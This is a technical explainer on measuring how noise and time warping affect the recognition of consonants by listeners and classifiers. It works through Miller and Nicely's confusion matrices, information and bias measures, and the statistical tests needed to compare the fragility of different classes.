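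The adaptive compression had the highest error rate in noise, but it made even more errors in quiet. A measure based on the accuracy lost between quiet and noise would therefore rank it as the most robust of all 17. The relative corruption error has the same flaw.

Of the noise types, white noise did the most damage to plain mel energies but was the easiest to compensate for. Babble did less damage, but the pipelines compensated for less of it.

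There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. Schatz and colleagues chose each pipeline's settings using the same noisy recordings on which they reported results, which favours pipelines with adjustable settings. They also found that RASTA's large advantage on syllables recorded in isolation almost disappeared on syllables cut from sentences. RASTA filters each band over time, so its output depends on the sound just before, and it works unusually well after silence. A feature that does well on isolated syllables may therefore do much worse in running speech.

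### From a stable representation to a stable decision

A stable representation limits how far the scores can move, but whether the decision changes also depends on the margin. Suppose a classifier computes its raw scores as weighted sums of the features, as the linear rule in the noise section did with samples. Let m be the margin in raw scores and w the difference between the weights of the predicted class and those of the runner-up. A warp can reduce the margin by at most ‖w‖ times the change in the features, so the runner-up cannot overtake as long as

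sup|τ'(t)| < m / (C · ‖w‖ · ‖x‖)

With C = 16 and ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ = 1, a token with a margin of 0.4 is safe up to a warp of 2.5%, while one with a margin of 0.02 is safe only up to 0.125% under the same representation. C is the same for every class, so if one class fails under a milder warp than another, either its margins are smaller or the warp pushes its features more directly towards a rival class.

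The formula gives a worst case, and a trained classifier can do much better. Andén and Mallat note that small warps change a stable representation almost linearly, so the changes lie mainly along a limited set of directions. A classifier can learn weights at right angles to those directions, so that its scores hardly change even if the features move as far as C allows.

A classifier's stability under a warp depends on how far the warp moves a sound compared with the distance to the nearest other class. A small C alone does not make decisions safer. For example, dividing every feature by ten makes C ten times smaller, but it also brings the classes ten times closer together.

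Too much averaging reduces that distance. MFCCs with a 740 ms window tolerate far larger shifts than those with a 23 ms window, but they misclassified 60.5% of phone segments. For example, voice onset time differs by only about 55 ms between a typical /d/ and a typical /t/, so a window several times longer can average much of the difference away.

Andén and colleagues measured such a loss directly by shifting the frequency bands of a speech recording by different amounts in time, which misaligned its harmonics and clearly altered the sound. With a window as long as the recording, ordinary time scattering changed by only 7% of its norm, while the joint version changed by 41%. For a single click, whose energy the shifts spread into a sweep, the figures were 9% and 90%. If two classes differ mainly in how their frequencies line up in time, time scattering with such a long window gives a classifier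 little information to tell them apart.

The right amount of averaging depends on the recordings as well as on the classes. *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Improving Generalization in Low-Resourced Spoken Language Identification* (Dey, Singh and Saha, 2023) used scattering to identify five South Asian languages. On one collection of broadcast news, a 32 ms window worked best, with an error rate of 7.5% compared with 9.7% for MFCCs. A 256 ms window at least doubled the errors. On telephone conversations, the best window was 128 ms. Scattering along log-frequency, which had helped with TIMIT's phone segments, did not improve the results.

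Scattering's advantage over MFCCs didn't always carry over to new recordings either. When Dey and colleagues trained on a second collection of news recordings and tested on the first, MFCCs had an error rate of 36.5%, while every version of scattering had at least 41%. The two collections differed in much more than timing, and a guarantee about small warps doesn't cover those other differences.

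## What does a confusion matrix show when the noise level is varied?

A confusion matrix has one row for each class of sound and one column for each possible answer, and each cell counts how often listeners or classifiers gave that answer for that class. A single matrix shows which classes a given amount of noise damages most and what they are mistaken for. A series of matrices at different noise levels also shows the order in which classes fail and how the errors spread. The standard example is a 1955 experiment with human listeners, and its methods apply equally to classifiers.

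### Miller and Nicely's experiment

Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, tested 16 consonants spoken before the vowel of "father". Five women took turns reading out a random list of 200 syllables while the other four wrote down a consonant for each, guessing if necessary. This gave 4,000 responses per condition, about 250 per consonant. The responses are not all independent, because four listeners heard each of the 1,000 spoken syllables.

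Six of the 17 conditions had white noise at SNRs from −18 to +12 dB, with frequencies from 200 to 6,500 Hz. In the other 11, a filter removed the high or low frequencies of the speech, with the noise set to give an SNR of +12 dB for unfiltered speech.

Miller and Nicely set the SNR by the peak reading on a level meter, which occurred during the vowel, so the consonants' SNRs were much lower than the stated ones. The results therefore show how well each consonant can be recognized in noise at its usual strength, not how distinctive it would be if all were equally loud.

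### The matrix at −12 dB

At −12 dB, the listeners got 1,080 of 4,000 responses right (27%), compared with the 6% expected from random guessing. Per-class recall, the share of a class's tokens identified correctly, varied widely around that average.

| Consonant | Correct | Recall | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| /n/ | 145 of 260 | 56% | /m/ (84) |
| /m/ | 109 of 212 | 51% | /n/ (60) |
| /sh/ | 115 of 284 | 40% | /t/ (32) |
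| /f/ | 85 of 256 | 33% | /th/ (34) |
| /zh/ | 77 of 232 | 33% | /z/ (39) |
| /v/ | 71 of 236 | 30% | /b/ (37) |
| /k/ | 62 of 236 | 26% | /p/ (50) |
| /b/ | 60 of 256 | 23% | /v/ (44) |
| /s/ | 53 of 232 | 23% | /sh/ (48) |
| /d/ | 48 of 232 | 21% | /g/ (35) |
| /p/ | 51 of 256 | 20% | /k/ (65) |
| /t/ | 57 of 292 | 20% | /k/ (74) |
| /z/ | 40 of 236 | 17% | /d/ (29) |
| /th/ | 45 of 272 | 17% | /f/ (63) |
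| /dh/ | 33 of 268 | 12% | /b/ (53) |
| /g/ | 29 of 240 | 12% | /d/ and /zh/ (38 each) |

Although recall for /p/ was very low, 169 of the 256 responses to it were /p/, /t/ or /k/, and 227 were voiceless consonants. The listeners usually heard that the consonant was voiceless, and often that it was a stop, but could not tell where in the mouth it was made. Similarly, 60 of the 103 errors on /m/ were /n/, the only other nasal in the test.

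### Following one row across noise levels

A confusion pattern is one row of the matrix plotted against SNR, with each count divided by the row total. *Consonant recognition and the articulation index* (Allen, 2005) replots Miller and Nicely's data this way, and the row for /t/ is a good example.

| SNR | Heard as /t/ | Heard as /p/ | Heard as /k/ | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −18 dB | 12% | 7% | 10% | 71% |
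| −12 dB | 20% | 22% | 25% | 33% |
| −6 dB | 34% | 29% | 23% | 14% |
| 0 dB | 77% | 12% | 11% | under 1% |
| +6 dB | 92% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

As the SNR rose from −18 to −12 dB, the listeners heard more of the speech but mistook /t/ for /p/ and /k/ more often. Allen explains that they were ruling out other answers. At the lowest SNR, listeners guess among all 16 consonants. As the noise gets weaker, they can exclude first the voiced consonants and then the voiceless fricatives, which leaves only /p/, /t/ and /k/, so a guess is right one time in three. For the nasals, two candidates remain, so a guess is right half the time. More frequent confusion between particular sounds can therefore mean that recognition is improving. At the same low recall, errors concentrated on one or two classes can indicate better recognition than errors spread over all of them.

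A confusion pattern can also describe a single recording, as in *The role of cue enhancement and frequency fine-tuning* (2019), which tested people with hearing loss at 0, 6 and 12 dB and in quiet. Averaging over a class can hide differences between its recordings. For example, if half the recordings of /t/ fail suddenly at 5 dB and the other half at −5 dB, the average falls in two steps even though each recording fails in one.

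### Per-class SNR50

Plotting the diagonal cell of each class's row against SNR gives that class its own stability curve and SNR50. Miller and Nicely had no condition without noise, but recall at +12 dB can stand in for recall in quiet. For /t/ it was 98% (252 of 256), and halfway between that and chance is 52%. Interpolating between recall of 34% at −6 dB and 77% at 0 dB gives an SNR50 of −3.5 dB. The same calculation gives about −2 dB for /p/, −1 dB for /k/ and −12 dB for /n/. The noise needed to bring recall halfway to chance is therefore roughly 9 dB stronger for /n/ than for /t/.

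The differences among the three stops are less certain, because the measured levels were 6 dB apart. SNR50 also hides a weakness of /p/. Even at +12 dB, its recall was only 85%, compared with 91% for /k/, and listeners mistook 41 of 284 /p/ sounds for /k/. But /p/ has a slightly better SNR50 than /k/, because SNR50 measures the fall from each sound's recall at +12 dB. A table of SNR50s should therefore also give recall at the mildest noise level.

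These thresholds apply to white noise only. To make results easier to transfer, Allen replaced the SNR with the articulation index (AI), which averages, over 20 frequency bands, how far the speech rises above the noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. His formula for average accuracy is

P = 1 − (1 − 2^(−H)) · e^AI

where e is the error rate that would remain at an AI of 1, and H is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, H is 4 and P starts at 1/16. Allen fitted e = 0.00254. The formula then gives 28%, 48%, 69%, 85% and 94% for the five SNRs from −12 to +12 dB, close to the measured 27%, 47%, 72%, 83% and 91%. At −18 dB it gives 15%, but the listeners managed only 8%. For single consonants, a curve of this form fitted 11 of the 16. It failed for the nasals, whose candidates drop from 16 to two at very low SNRs, so H isn't constant for them.

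### Row entropy

Row entropy measures how widely the responses to one class are spread:

H(i) = −Σ p(j|i) log2 p(j|i)

Here p(j|i) is the share of class i's tokens that received answer j, and the sum runs over all answers. The entropy is 0 bits if every token in the class gets the same answer, and 4 bits if the responses are spread evenly over 16 answers. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would produce the same entropy.

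In Miller and Nicely's data, the responses to /p/ had an entropy of 3.9 bits at −18 dB, equivalent to about 15 equally likely answers, and 3.0 bits at −12 dB, equivalent to 8. For /m/ at −12 dB, the entropy was 2.0 bits, equivalent to 4. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. A classifier that labels every /p/ as /k/ has zero entropy and zero recall for /p/, so the two figures have to be read together.

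### Transmitted information

Transmitted information describes a whole matrix. It measures how much knowing the answer reduces the uncertainty about what the talker said:

T = −Σ p(i,j) log2 [p(i) p(j) / p(i,j)]

where p(i,j) is the share of all responses in the cell for sound i and answer j, p(i) is that sound's share of the test and p(j) is that answer's share of the responses. If the answers have nothing to do with the sounds, p(i,j) equals p(i)p(j), every logarithm is zero and so is T. If every answer is correct, T is the entropy of the list of sounds, which is 4 bits for 16 equally frequent consonants.

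Miller and Nicely ran a smaller experiment at −12 dB with only the six stops, whose matrix is convenient for working through the formula.

| Spoken | /p/ | /t/ | /k/ | /b/ | /d/ | /g/ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /p/ | 117 | 58 | 115 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 316 |
| /t/ | 74 | 101 | 103 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 296 |
| /k/ | 105 | 109 | 153 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 384 |
| /b/ | 13 | 9 | 10 | 217 | 45 | 26 | 320 |
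| /d/ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 47 | 200 | 117 | 376 |
| /g/ | 3 | 11 | 8 | 45 | 147 | 94 | 308 |

To measure a single feature, the analyst merges the classes that share it. For voicing, the 36 cells collapse into four: 935 voiceless answers to voiceless stops, 61 voiced answers to voiceless stops, 66 voiceless answers to voiced stops, and 938 voiced answers to voiced stops. Dividing by 2,000 and putting these into the formula gives

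T = 0.424 − 0.092 − 0.097 + 0.424 = 0.66 bits

out of a possible 1. Merging by place instead gives only 0.09 of 1.58 bits. The full six-by-six matrix gives 0.80 of 2.58 bits, so voicing accounts for most of what the listeners heard, although they identified only 44% of the stops.

Transmitted information also corrects for chance accuracy, which differs between features. At −18 dB in the main experiment, listeners were right about nasality in 80% of their responses. But only two of the 16 consonants are nasal, so random guessing would be right 78% of the time. The transmitted information was almost zero, at 0.008 bits.

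### Which features survive

Besides voicing, nasality and place, Miller and Nicely used affrication and duration. Affrication separates the fricatives from the stops and nasals. Duration separates the long consonants /s/, /sh/, /z/ and /zh/ from the rest. The table gives the information each feature transmitted as a percentage of its maximum.

| SNR | Voicing | Nasality | Affrication | Duration | Place | All 16 consonants |
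|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −18 dB | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −12 dB | 52 | 49 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 24 |
| −6 dB | 81 | 73 | 28 | 31 | 16 | 46 |
| 0 dB | 95 | 91 | 62 | 60 | 37 | 70 |
| +6 dB | 96 | 100 | 78 | 78 | 55 | 81 |
| +12 dB | 97 | 102 | 85 | 93 | 71 | 89 |

The 102% value arises because Miller and Nicely calculated the maxima as if all syllables were equally frequent, but the frequencies were only approximately equal. Place of articulation was about as audible at +6 dB as voicing was at −12 dB, a difference of 18 dB. Affrication and duration fell in between.

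Miller and Nicely concluded that listeners perceive the five features almost independently, as if each had its own channel. The percentages alone can't establish this, because the features overlap. For example, all the long consonants are fricatives, so a listener who hears that a consonant is long also knows it is a fricative. The maximum information in each of the five features adds up to 4.89 bits, although the 16 consonants carry only 4 bits.

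Wang and Bilger addressed this overlap in *Consonant confusions in noise* (1973). Their method first picks the feature that transmits the largest share of its information. It then holds that feature constant, measures how much each of the others adds, picks the best, and repeats until the remaining features add less than 1% of the total. In Miller and Nicely's data, pooled over the six SNRs, the method picked nasality, then voicing, duration, affrication and a place feature, which together accounted for 97% of the transmitted information.

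When Wang and Bilger ran listening tests with other sets of syllables, the features that best explained listeners' confusions changed with the syllables and the noise, and several different sets of features often fitted equally well. Only voicing, nasality and possibly lip rounding were consistently important. How fragile place of articulation appears therefore depends partly on how the analyst divides the mouth into positions. Miller and Nicely used just three, front, middle and back, and called place the most superficial and unsatisfactory of their features. Researchers still use this kind of analysis, for example with cochlear implants in *Within-electrode temporal envelope processing predicts multi-channel speech outcomes* (2026).

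### Low-pass and high-pass filtering

A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, affected the features in much the same way as noise, but a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, affected them quite differently. The effects differed even between two conditions with nearly equal accuracy, in which listeners identified 50% of the consonants from the 200 to 600 Hz band alone and 51% from the 2,000 to 5,000 Hz band alone.

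| Band | Voicing | Nasality | Affrication | Duration | Place | All, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–600 Hz | 83% | 96% | 61% | 34% | 15% | 2.16 |
| 2,000–5,000 Hz | 28% | 29% | 23% | 53% | 32% | 1.58 |

With low-pass filtering, listeners still heard voicing and nasality, and their errors stayed within small groups of sounds. With high-pass filtering, the errors scattered over the whole matrix, so the right answer was hard to infer from a wrong one. Low-pass speech therefore transmitted more information than high-pass speech at the same accuracy. Transmitted information matters more in connected speech, because listeners can correct predictable errors from context more easily, but accuracy matters more in a test of isolated command words, where any wrong answer is equally useless.

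White noise resembles a low-pass filter because it masks the weak high frequencies of speech first. High-pass filtering is harder to compare because the filtered recordings also contained noise, which masked part of what the filter had left and so narrowed the band further. Miller and Nicely judged from informal listening without noise that this narrowing didn't explain the whole difference.

They also tested informally whether the lost features made no difference. They rewrote English texts, using a single consonant for each group that a low-pass filter should make indistinguishable, for example /t/ for all of /p/, /t/ and /k/. The texts were intelligible when read aloud over a good system, but sounded like speech with a strong accent or a speech defect. They sounded just like normal speech when everything above 1,000 Hz was removed, or in noise at about 0 dB.

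### Fragile classes and favoured answers

A class can have high recall because the listener or classifier defaults to its label when the evidence is weak. Suppose a classifier receives 100 tokens each of /p/, /t/ and /k/ in strong noise and tends to choose /t/ for unclear tokens (the counts are invented).

| Spoken | Answered /p/ | Answered /t/ | Answered /k/ | Recall | Precision | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
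| /p/ | 42 | 50 | 8 | 42% | 79% | 1.40 |
| /t/ | 3 | 94 | 3 | 94% | 48% | 1.55 |
| /k/ | 8 | 50 | 42 | 42% | 79% | 1.40 |

By recall, /t/ is by far the most robust class, but this is misleading because more than half of the /t/ answers are wrong. Precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct, reflects these errors, but it isn't a measure of robustness either. It would make /t/ the most fragile class, and it also changes with the number of tokens of each class in the test.

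The measure d' combines the hit rate H, which is the recall, with the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of all other tokens that receive this label:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. For /t/, H is 0.94 and F is 0.50, which gives 1.55 − 0 = 1.55. For /p/, H is 0.42 and F is 0.055, which gives −0.20 + 1.60 = 1.40. The large difference in recall almost disappears. *Adaptive Syllable Training Improves Phoneme Identification in Older Listeners* computes d' for each consonant in this way, and *English vowel identification in quiet and noise* does so for each vowel and noise condition. When H or F is exactly 0 or 1, d' is infinite, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly, for example by adding half a response to each.

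A similarity choice model separates the two influences explicitly. The psychologist R. D. Luce proposed the standard version in 1963:

p(j|i) = b(j) s(i,j) / Σ b(k) s(i,k)

Here b(j) is the bias towards answer j, and s(i,j) is the similarity of sounds i and j, which is the same in both directions and equals 1 for a sound compared with itself. The sum runs over all answers k. For any pair of classes, the similarity is

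s(i,j) = sqrt[p(j|i) p(i|j) / (p(i|i) p(j|j))]

and the ratio of the biases is

b(j)/b(i) = sqrt[p(j|i) p(j|j) / (p(i|i) p(i|j))]

In the example, the bias towards /t/ is about six times as strong as the bias towards /p/ or /k/, and every pair has a similarity of about 0.19. With all biases set equal, each class has a recall of 72%. The noise therefore damaged all three equally, and the difference in recall came entirely from the classifier's bias towards /t/.

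*Modeling the Effects of Choice-Set Size* (2004) found that readers identifying letters and words benefit less from a shorter list of possible answers than Luce's model and similar ones predict. Such a model, if fitted with 16 consonants, may therefore give wrong predictions when only six are possible answers.

Research on letters also suggests why bias matters more as noise gets stronger. *Revealing the influence of bias in a letter acuity identification task* found that people named some letters too often and others too rarely, and that this imbalance faded as the letters got larger. A model with the same bias at every size predicted the change well, because bias affects answers less when the signal is strong. Barhoom, Joshi and Schmidtmann, in *The influence of similarity, sensitivity and bias on letter identification*, later studied similarity between letters as a third cause of errors.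 If speech classifiers behave similarly, a preference that is invisible in quiet can separate the stability curves at low SNRs.

Miller and Nicely's matrices contain such preferences. At −18 dB, their listeners heard almost nothing of the consonants, yet they answered /k/ 328 times and /zh/ 172 times. Recall was 10% for /k/ and 5% for /zh/, but precision was about the same, at 7% and 6%. These figures are rough because they are based on only 24 and 11 correct answers, but the higher recall for /k/ looks like the result of listeners preferring that answer rather than hearing the sound better.

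In the six-stop experiment, listeners could barely tell /d/ from /g/ and simply preferred to answer /d/. Among the responses that were either /d/ or /g/, they chose /d/ for 63% of the /d/ tokens and 61% of the /g/ tokens. This preference makes /g/ look much more fragile than /d/ when only recall is compared (31% against 53%). The d' values, 1.20 for /d/ and 0.82 for /g/, correct for only part of it. They pool the false alarms from /g/ with those from the voiceless stops, which listeners rarely mistook for /d/, and this lowers the overall false-alarm rate. When one pair accounts for most of the errors, it is better to compare the two classes directly.

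### Asymmetric confusions

In the same experiment, listeners heard /g/ as /d/ 48% of the time but /d/ as /g/ only 31% of the time. Allen isolates such asymmetries by splitting the matrix of row percentages, A, into a symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, and a skew part, (A − Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. For /d/ and /g/, the symmetric part is 39% and the skew part is about 8 percentage points. In the /t/ row of the main experiment, most skew values were below 1 point and the largest were about 5 points.

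Allen attributes the skew part to bias, but the sound itself can also cause it. Noise can hide the high-frequency burst that distinguishes /t/ from /p/, while steady noise is less likely to add one to a /p/. The rest of the matrix helps separate the two causes. A bias towards one label raises its whole column, whereas a lost burst mainly affects the classes that differ by that burst. In the six-stop matrix, listeners also heard /g/ as /b/ more often than /b/ as /g/ (15% against 8%), so they seem to have generally avoided answering /g/.

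An experimenter can measure this preference in a classifier by playing it the noise without speech and counting the labels it gives. This also reveals any preference that the noise itself creates. White noise sounds somewhat like a fricative, so a classifier may label it /s/ or /f/ even if it doesn't favor those labels in quiet. The classifier would then seem to recognize those sounds even in noise that completely covered them.

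### Grouping the classes

An analyst can find groups of confusable classes by converting each pair's confusions into a distance. Yu and Do (2023), in *Perceptual and featural measures of mandarin consonant similarity*, add the confusions in both directions, divide by the total number of tokens of the two classes, and subtract the result from 1. They then build a tree by repeatedly joining the two closest classes or groups.

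Among the six stops, the confusion rate is 39% for /d/ and /g/, 31% for /p/ and /k/ and for /t/ and /k/, and 22% for /p/ and /t/. Grouping the stops by average confusion rate joins /d/ with /g/ first, then /p/ with /k/, then adds /t/ to /p k/ and /b/ to /d g/. The average rate between the voiced and voiceless groups is only 2%. In Miller and Nicely's summary of the same matrix, listeners were right 44% of the time when they had to identify the exact consonant, 68% when confusions within /p k/ and within /d g/ counted as correct, and 94% when only voicing had to be right.

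These groups depend on the noise level. Yu and Do tested listeners in quiet and at 12 and 6 dB, but they built their tree from all three conditions together, so it can't show at which noise level each group forms. *Metric Learning for Phoneme Perception* (2018) uses three sets of confusion data to study how similar speech sounds are. Of Miller and Nicely's matrices, it focuses on the one at −12 dB, although many of those confusions are gone at 0 dB. Allen instead plots every row against SNR and looks for answers that rise and fall together.

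Grouping sounds by listeners' responses can also reveal pairs that phonetic features would separate. At −12 dB, the listeners heard /dh/, a fricative, as the stop /b/ 53 times, as /v/ 50 times and as /dh/ only 33 times. Allen finds that /b/, /v/ and /dh/ form a group at −6 dB too. *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison With Human Perception Results* (2016) compares recognisers with these listeners by sorting errors into manner, place and voicing. This method would record a manner error between /dh/ and /b/ but would not show that the confusion belongs to a stable group.

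### Matrices for classifiers and for warps

The same tables can be built for a classifier. UMD Linguistics' *Joselyn in Philly with the Acoustical Society of America* (2026) describes a repetition of Miller and Nicely's study with two speech models. Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same recording, whereas a listener's answer may vary, so filling a row for a classifier requires many recordings, or many noise samples added to each.

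For time-stretch or frequency warping, the experimenter builds one matrix per factor, with tokens processed at a factor of 1 as the reference. Lengthening and shortening a sound can cause different errors. Compression moves /t/ towards /d/, while stretching moves /d/ towards /t/. Raising all frequencies may turn /sh/ into /s/, and lowering them may do the reverse. Adding the matrices for factors of 0.8 and 1.25 would make these confusions look symmetric, even though at each factor they go in only one direction.

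Each class therefore needs two thresholds, one on each side of a factor of 1. If recall never falls halfway to chance while the labels remain valid, SNR50 has no direct equivalent. The experimenter can instead report the factor at which recall drops by a fixed amount, such as 5 percentage points, or the recall at the largest valid factor.

### Using scores in place of counts

An ordinary confusion matrix adds 1 to the cell of the predicted class, however close the decision was. A soft matrix adds each of the classifier's final scores, which sum to 1, to the matching cell in the token's row. In the earlier example, where noise narrowed the margin of a /ta/ without changing the answer, the ordinary matrix stays the same, but the soft one shows that /ka/ gained 0.14. Like the margin, a soft matrix can reveal sensitivity at mild noise levels, and it also shows which class the sound is moving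 towards.

A soft matrix, like the margin, depends on the partly arbitrary scale of the scores, so two networks can make identical decisions but have different soft recalls. Before comparing networks, the experimenter should use separate recordings to rescale the raw scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. This calibration may not hold in noise, so the experimenter should check it at each noise level.

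The entropy of a soft row can also hide how close individual tokens are to the decision boundary. The row's entropy is 1 bit if every /t/ scores 0.5 for /t/ and 0.5 for /k/, but also if half the tokens score 1 for /t/ and the other half score 1 for /k/. In the first case, a tiny change in the noise could change the predicted label of any token, while in the second, no token is close to the boundary. Averaging the entropy of each token's scores distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 bit for the first and 0 for the second.

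## When is a difference in fragility between two classes real?

A difference in fragility is real if it would probably recur with other talkers, recordings and stretches of noise, and if it comes from the sounds or the classifier rather than from the design of the test. It usually takes several hundred tokens per class to rule out chance, and a separate check to rule out each possible design flaw.

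### How many tokens a comparison needs

If a classifier gets a share p of n independent tokens right, the standard error of that recall is

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With 50 tokens and a recall of 60%, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points and the interval is about ±14 points, from 46% to 74%. On a stability curve that falls by 5 points per decibel, an error of 14 points shifts the estimated threshold by almost 3 dB.

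This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If all 50 tokens are right, it gives an interval of zero width, as if another 50 could not contain an error. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 50 right out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals on simulated test results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did well even with far fewer items.

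Comparing two classes takes more tokens than most people expect. To detect a difference between true recalls p₁ and p₂ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each class needs

n = [1.96 · sqrt(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · sqrt(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For 60% and 70%, n is 356. With 50 tokens per class, the same test would detect that difference only 18% of the time. Telling 95% from 90% takes 435 tokens per class. The 11,005 test clips of Speech Commands that Sarkar and colleagues used average 314 per word, slightly too few for either comparison.

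Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference. With 200 tokens per class, recalls of 60% and 70% have overlapping intervals of 53–67% and 64–76%, but the interval for the difference, 0.7 to 19.3 points, excludes zero.

### Talkers and repeated noise

These formulas assume independent tokens, but a talker who mumbles one /t/ probably mumbles the others too. If each talker contributes m tokens of a class, and the results for any two of that talker's tokens have correlation ρ, the variance of the recall grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a ρ of 0.2, five tokens from each of ten talkers give the same precision as 28 independent tokens, and the interval widens from ±14 to ±18 points.

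The usual remedy is to resample by talker. The program draws talkers at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It uses all of each drawn talker's results, across every class and noise level, to recalculate the recalls, thresholds and differences. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each quantity's values form its interval. Because each talker's /t/ and /k/ results stay together, anything that makes a talker hard to recognise in general partly cancels out of the difference.

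Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested resampling whole groups of recordings on simulated word errors from two speech recognisers. When errors within groups of 30 recordings had a correlation of 0.4, the highest they tried, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time if single recordings were resampled, and 96% of the time if whole groups were. On two sets of real conversations, resampling whole groups made the standard errors 1.6 and 2.3 times as large. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resamples whole speakers 1,000 times and tests on speakers not used for fitting. If a corpus has no speaker labels, the experimenter can estimate from the data which recordings depend on each other and resample those groups, as *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022)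 describes.

Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of talkers, because no resample contains a new voice. Miller and Nicely's experiment had five talkers, which allow only 126 different resamples.

Repeated noise draws also add less information than their number suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for language models that answer each question K times, which carries over to tokens tested with K noise samples:

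Var(recall) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Here x is a token's chance of being recognised, averaged over noise draws, Var(x) is how much that chance varies between tokens, and E(σ²) is the variance between draws for the same token, averaged over tokens. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Using four draws per token instead of one then halves the variance of the class average, so 50 tokens with four draws each give the same precision as 100 tokens with one draw each, despite needing twice as many draws. If half the tokens have a 95% chance and the rest 5%, four draws reduce the variance by only 14%. More draws give a better estimate of each token's threshold, but new tokens improve the estimate of the class average more.

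### One class under two conditions

When the same tokens of a class go through two conditions, such as white noise and babble, only the tokens whose results differ say anything about which condition is worse. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, a classifier gets 56 right in both conditions, 26 wrong in both, 14 right only in white noise and 4 right only in babble. McNemar's test compares the last two counts, b and c:

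z = (b − c) / sqrt(b + c)

Here z is 2.36, which gives a p-value of 0.018. Ignoring the pairing and treating the recalls of 70% and 60% as if they came from separate sets of tokens would raise the p-value to 0.14 and hide a fairly clear difference.

With few changed tokens, it is better to calculate the p-value from the binomial distribution. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the usual exact version too cautious. Its false-alarm rate was at most 3.7%, where 5% was allowed, so it missed more real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 simulated settings, and it gives a p-value of 0.019 in the example. Neither version allows for several tokens coming from one talker. When they do, the experimenter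 should resample the paired differences by talker.

To find out whether one class is more fragile than another, the experimenter has to test the difference between their drops in recall directly. Running a paired test on each class and checking which drops are significant can mislead. Suppose noise lowers recall of /t/ by 12 points, give or take 10, and recall of /k/ by 8 points, give or take 10. Only the drop for /t/ is statistically significant. But if the two estimates are independent, the difference between the drops is 4 points, give or take 14, so these results don't show that /t/ is more fragile.

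### Many pairs of classes

Ten classes form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally fragile, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences on average. Testing only the most and least robust classes, chosen after seeing the results, has the same problem, because choosing them already involved comparing every pair.

Holm's method keeps the risk of even one false difference below 5%. It sorts the 45 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false differences among those reported. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/45, then counts the differences with the k smallest p-values as real. This method is better for finding pairs worth further study, and Holm's is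 better for supporting a claim about a particular pair.

These corrections raise the number of tokens needed to detect 60% against 70% from 356 per class to about 760 at a level of 0.05/45. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs among nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas also notes that the number of resamples limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 resamples the minimum is about 0.001, barely below the 0.0011 that Holm's first step requires for ten classes, so a ten-class test needs at least 10,000.

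All of this concerns one trained classifier. In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) distinguish claims about a trained system from claims about the method that produced it. Claiming that a type of network loses /t/ first requires training several copies with different random seeds, and ideally on different training data. Using the same seed for two types of network doesn't make the comparison fair, because a seed that works well for one type can work badly for the other.

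### Toscano and Allen's study

In *Across- and Within-Consonant Errors for Isolated Syllables in Noise*, Toscano and Allen (2014) asked how much listeners' errors depend on the consonant and how much on the particular recording. They also asked whether error rates for single recordings follow the articulation index, under which the logarithm of the error rate falls steadily as the SNR rises.

Toscano and Allen used 896 tokens. They paired 16 consonants with four following vowels and used recordings of each syllable by 14 talkers, which gave 56 tokens per consonant. Listeners heard each token in quiet and in speech-shaped noise at −22, −20, −16, −10 and −2 dB, then chose one of 64 syllables or reported hearing only noise. They reported only noise on 12% of trials, which Toscano and Allen scored as random guesses. The analysis covers 25 listeners with normal hearing. The full set of 5,376 trials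 took about 15 hours, and not all listeners finished it.

Averaged over all tokens of a consonant, error rates mostly followed the smooth curve, but they varied widely between consonants, with a standard deviation of more than 22 points below −10 dB and still 13 points in quiet. Most single tokens went from almost no errors to near-chance performance within about 10 dB. Tokens of the same consonant did so at very different noise levels, which is why their average changes smoothly.

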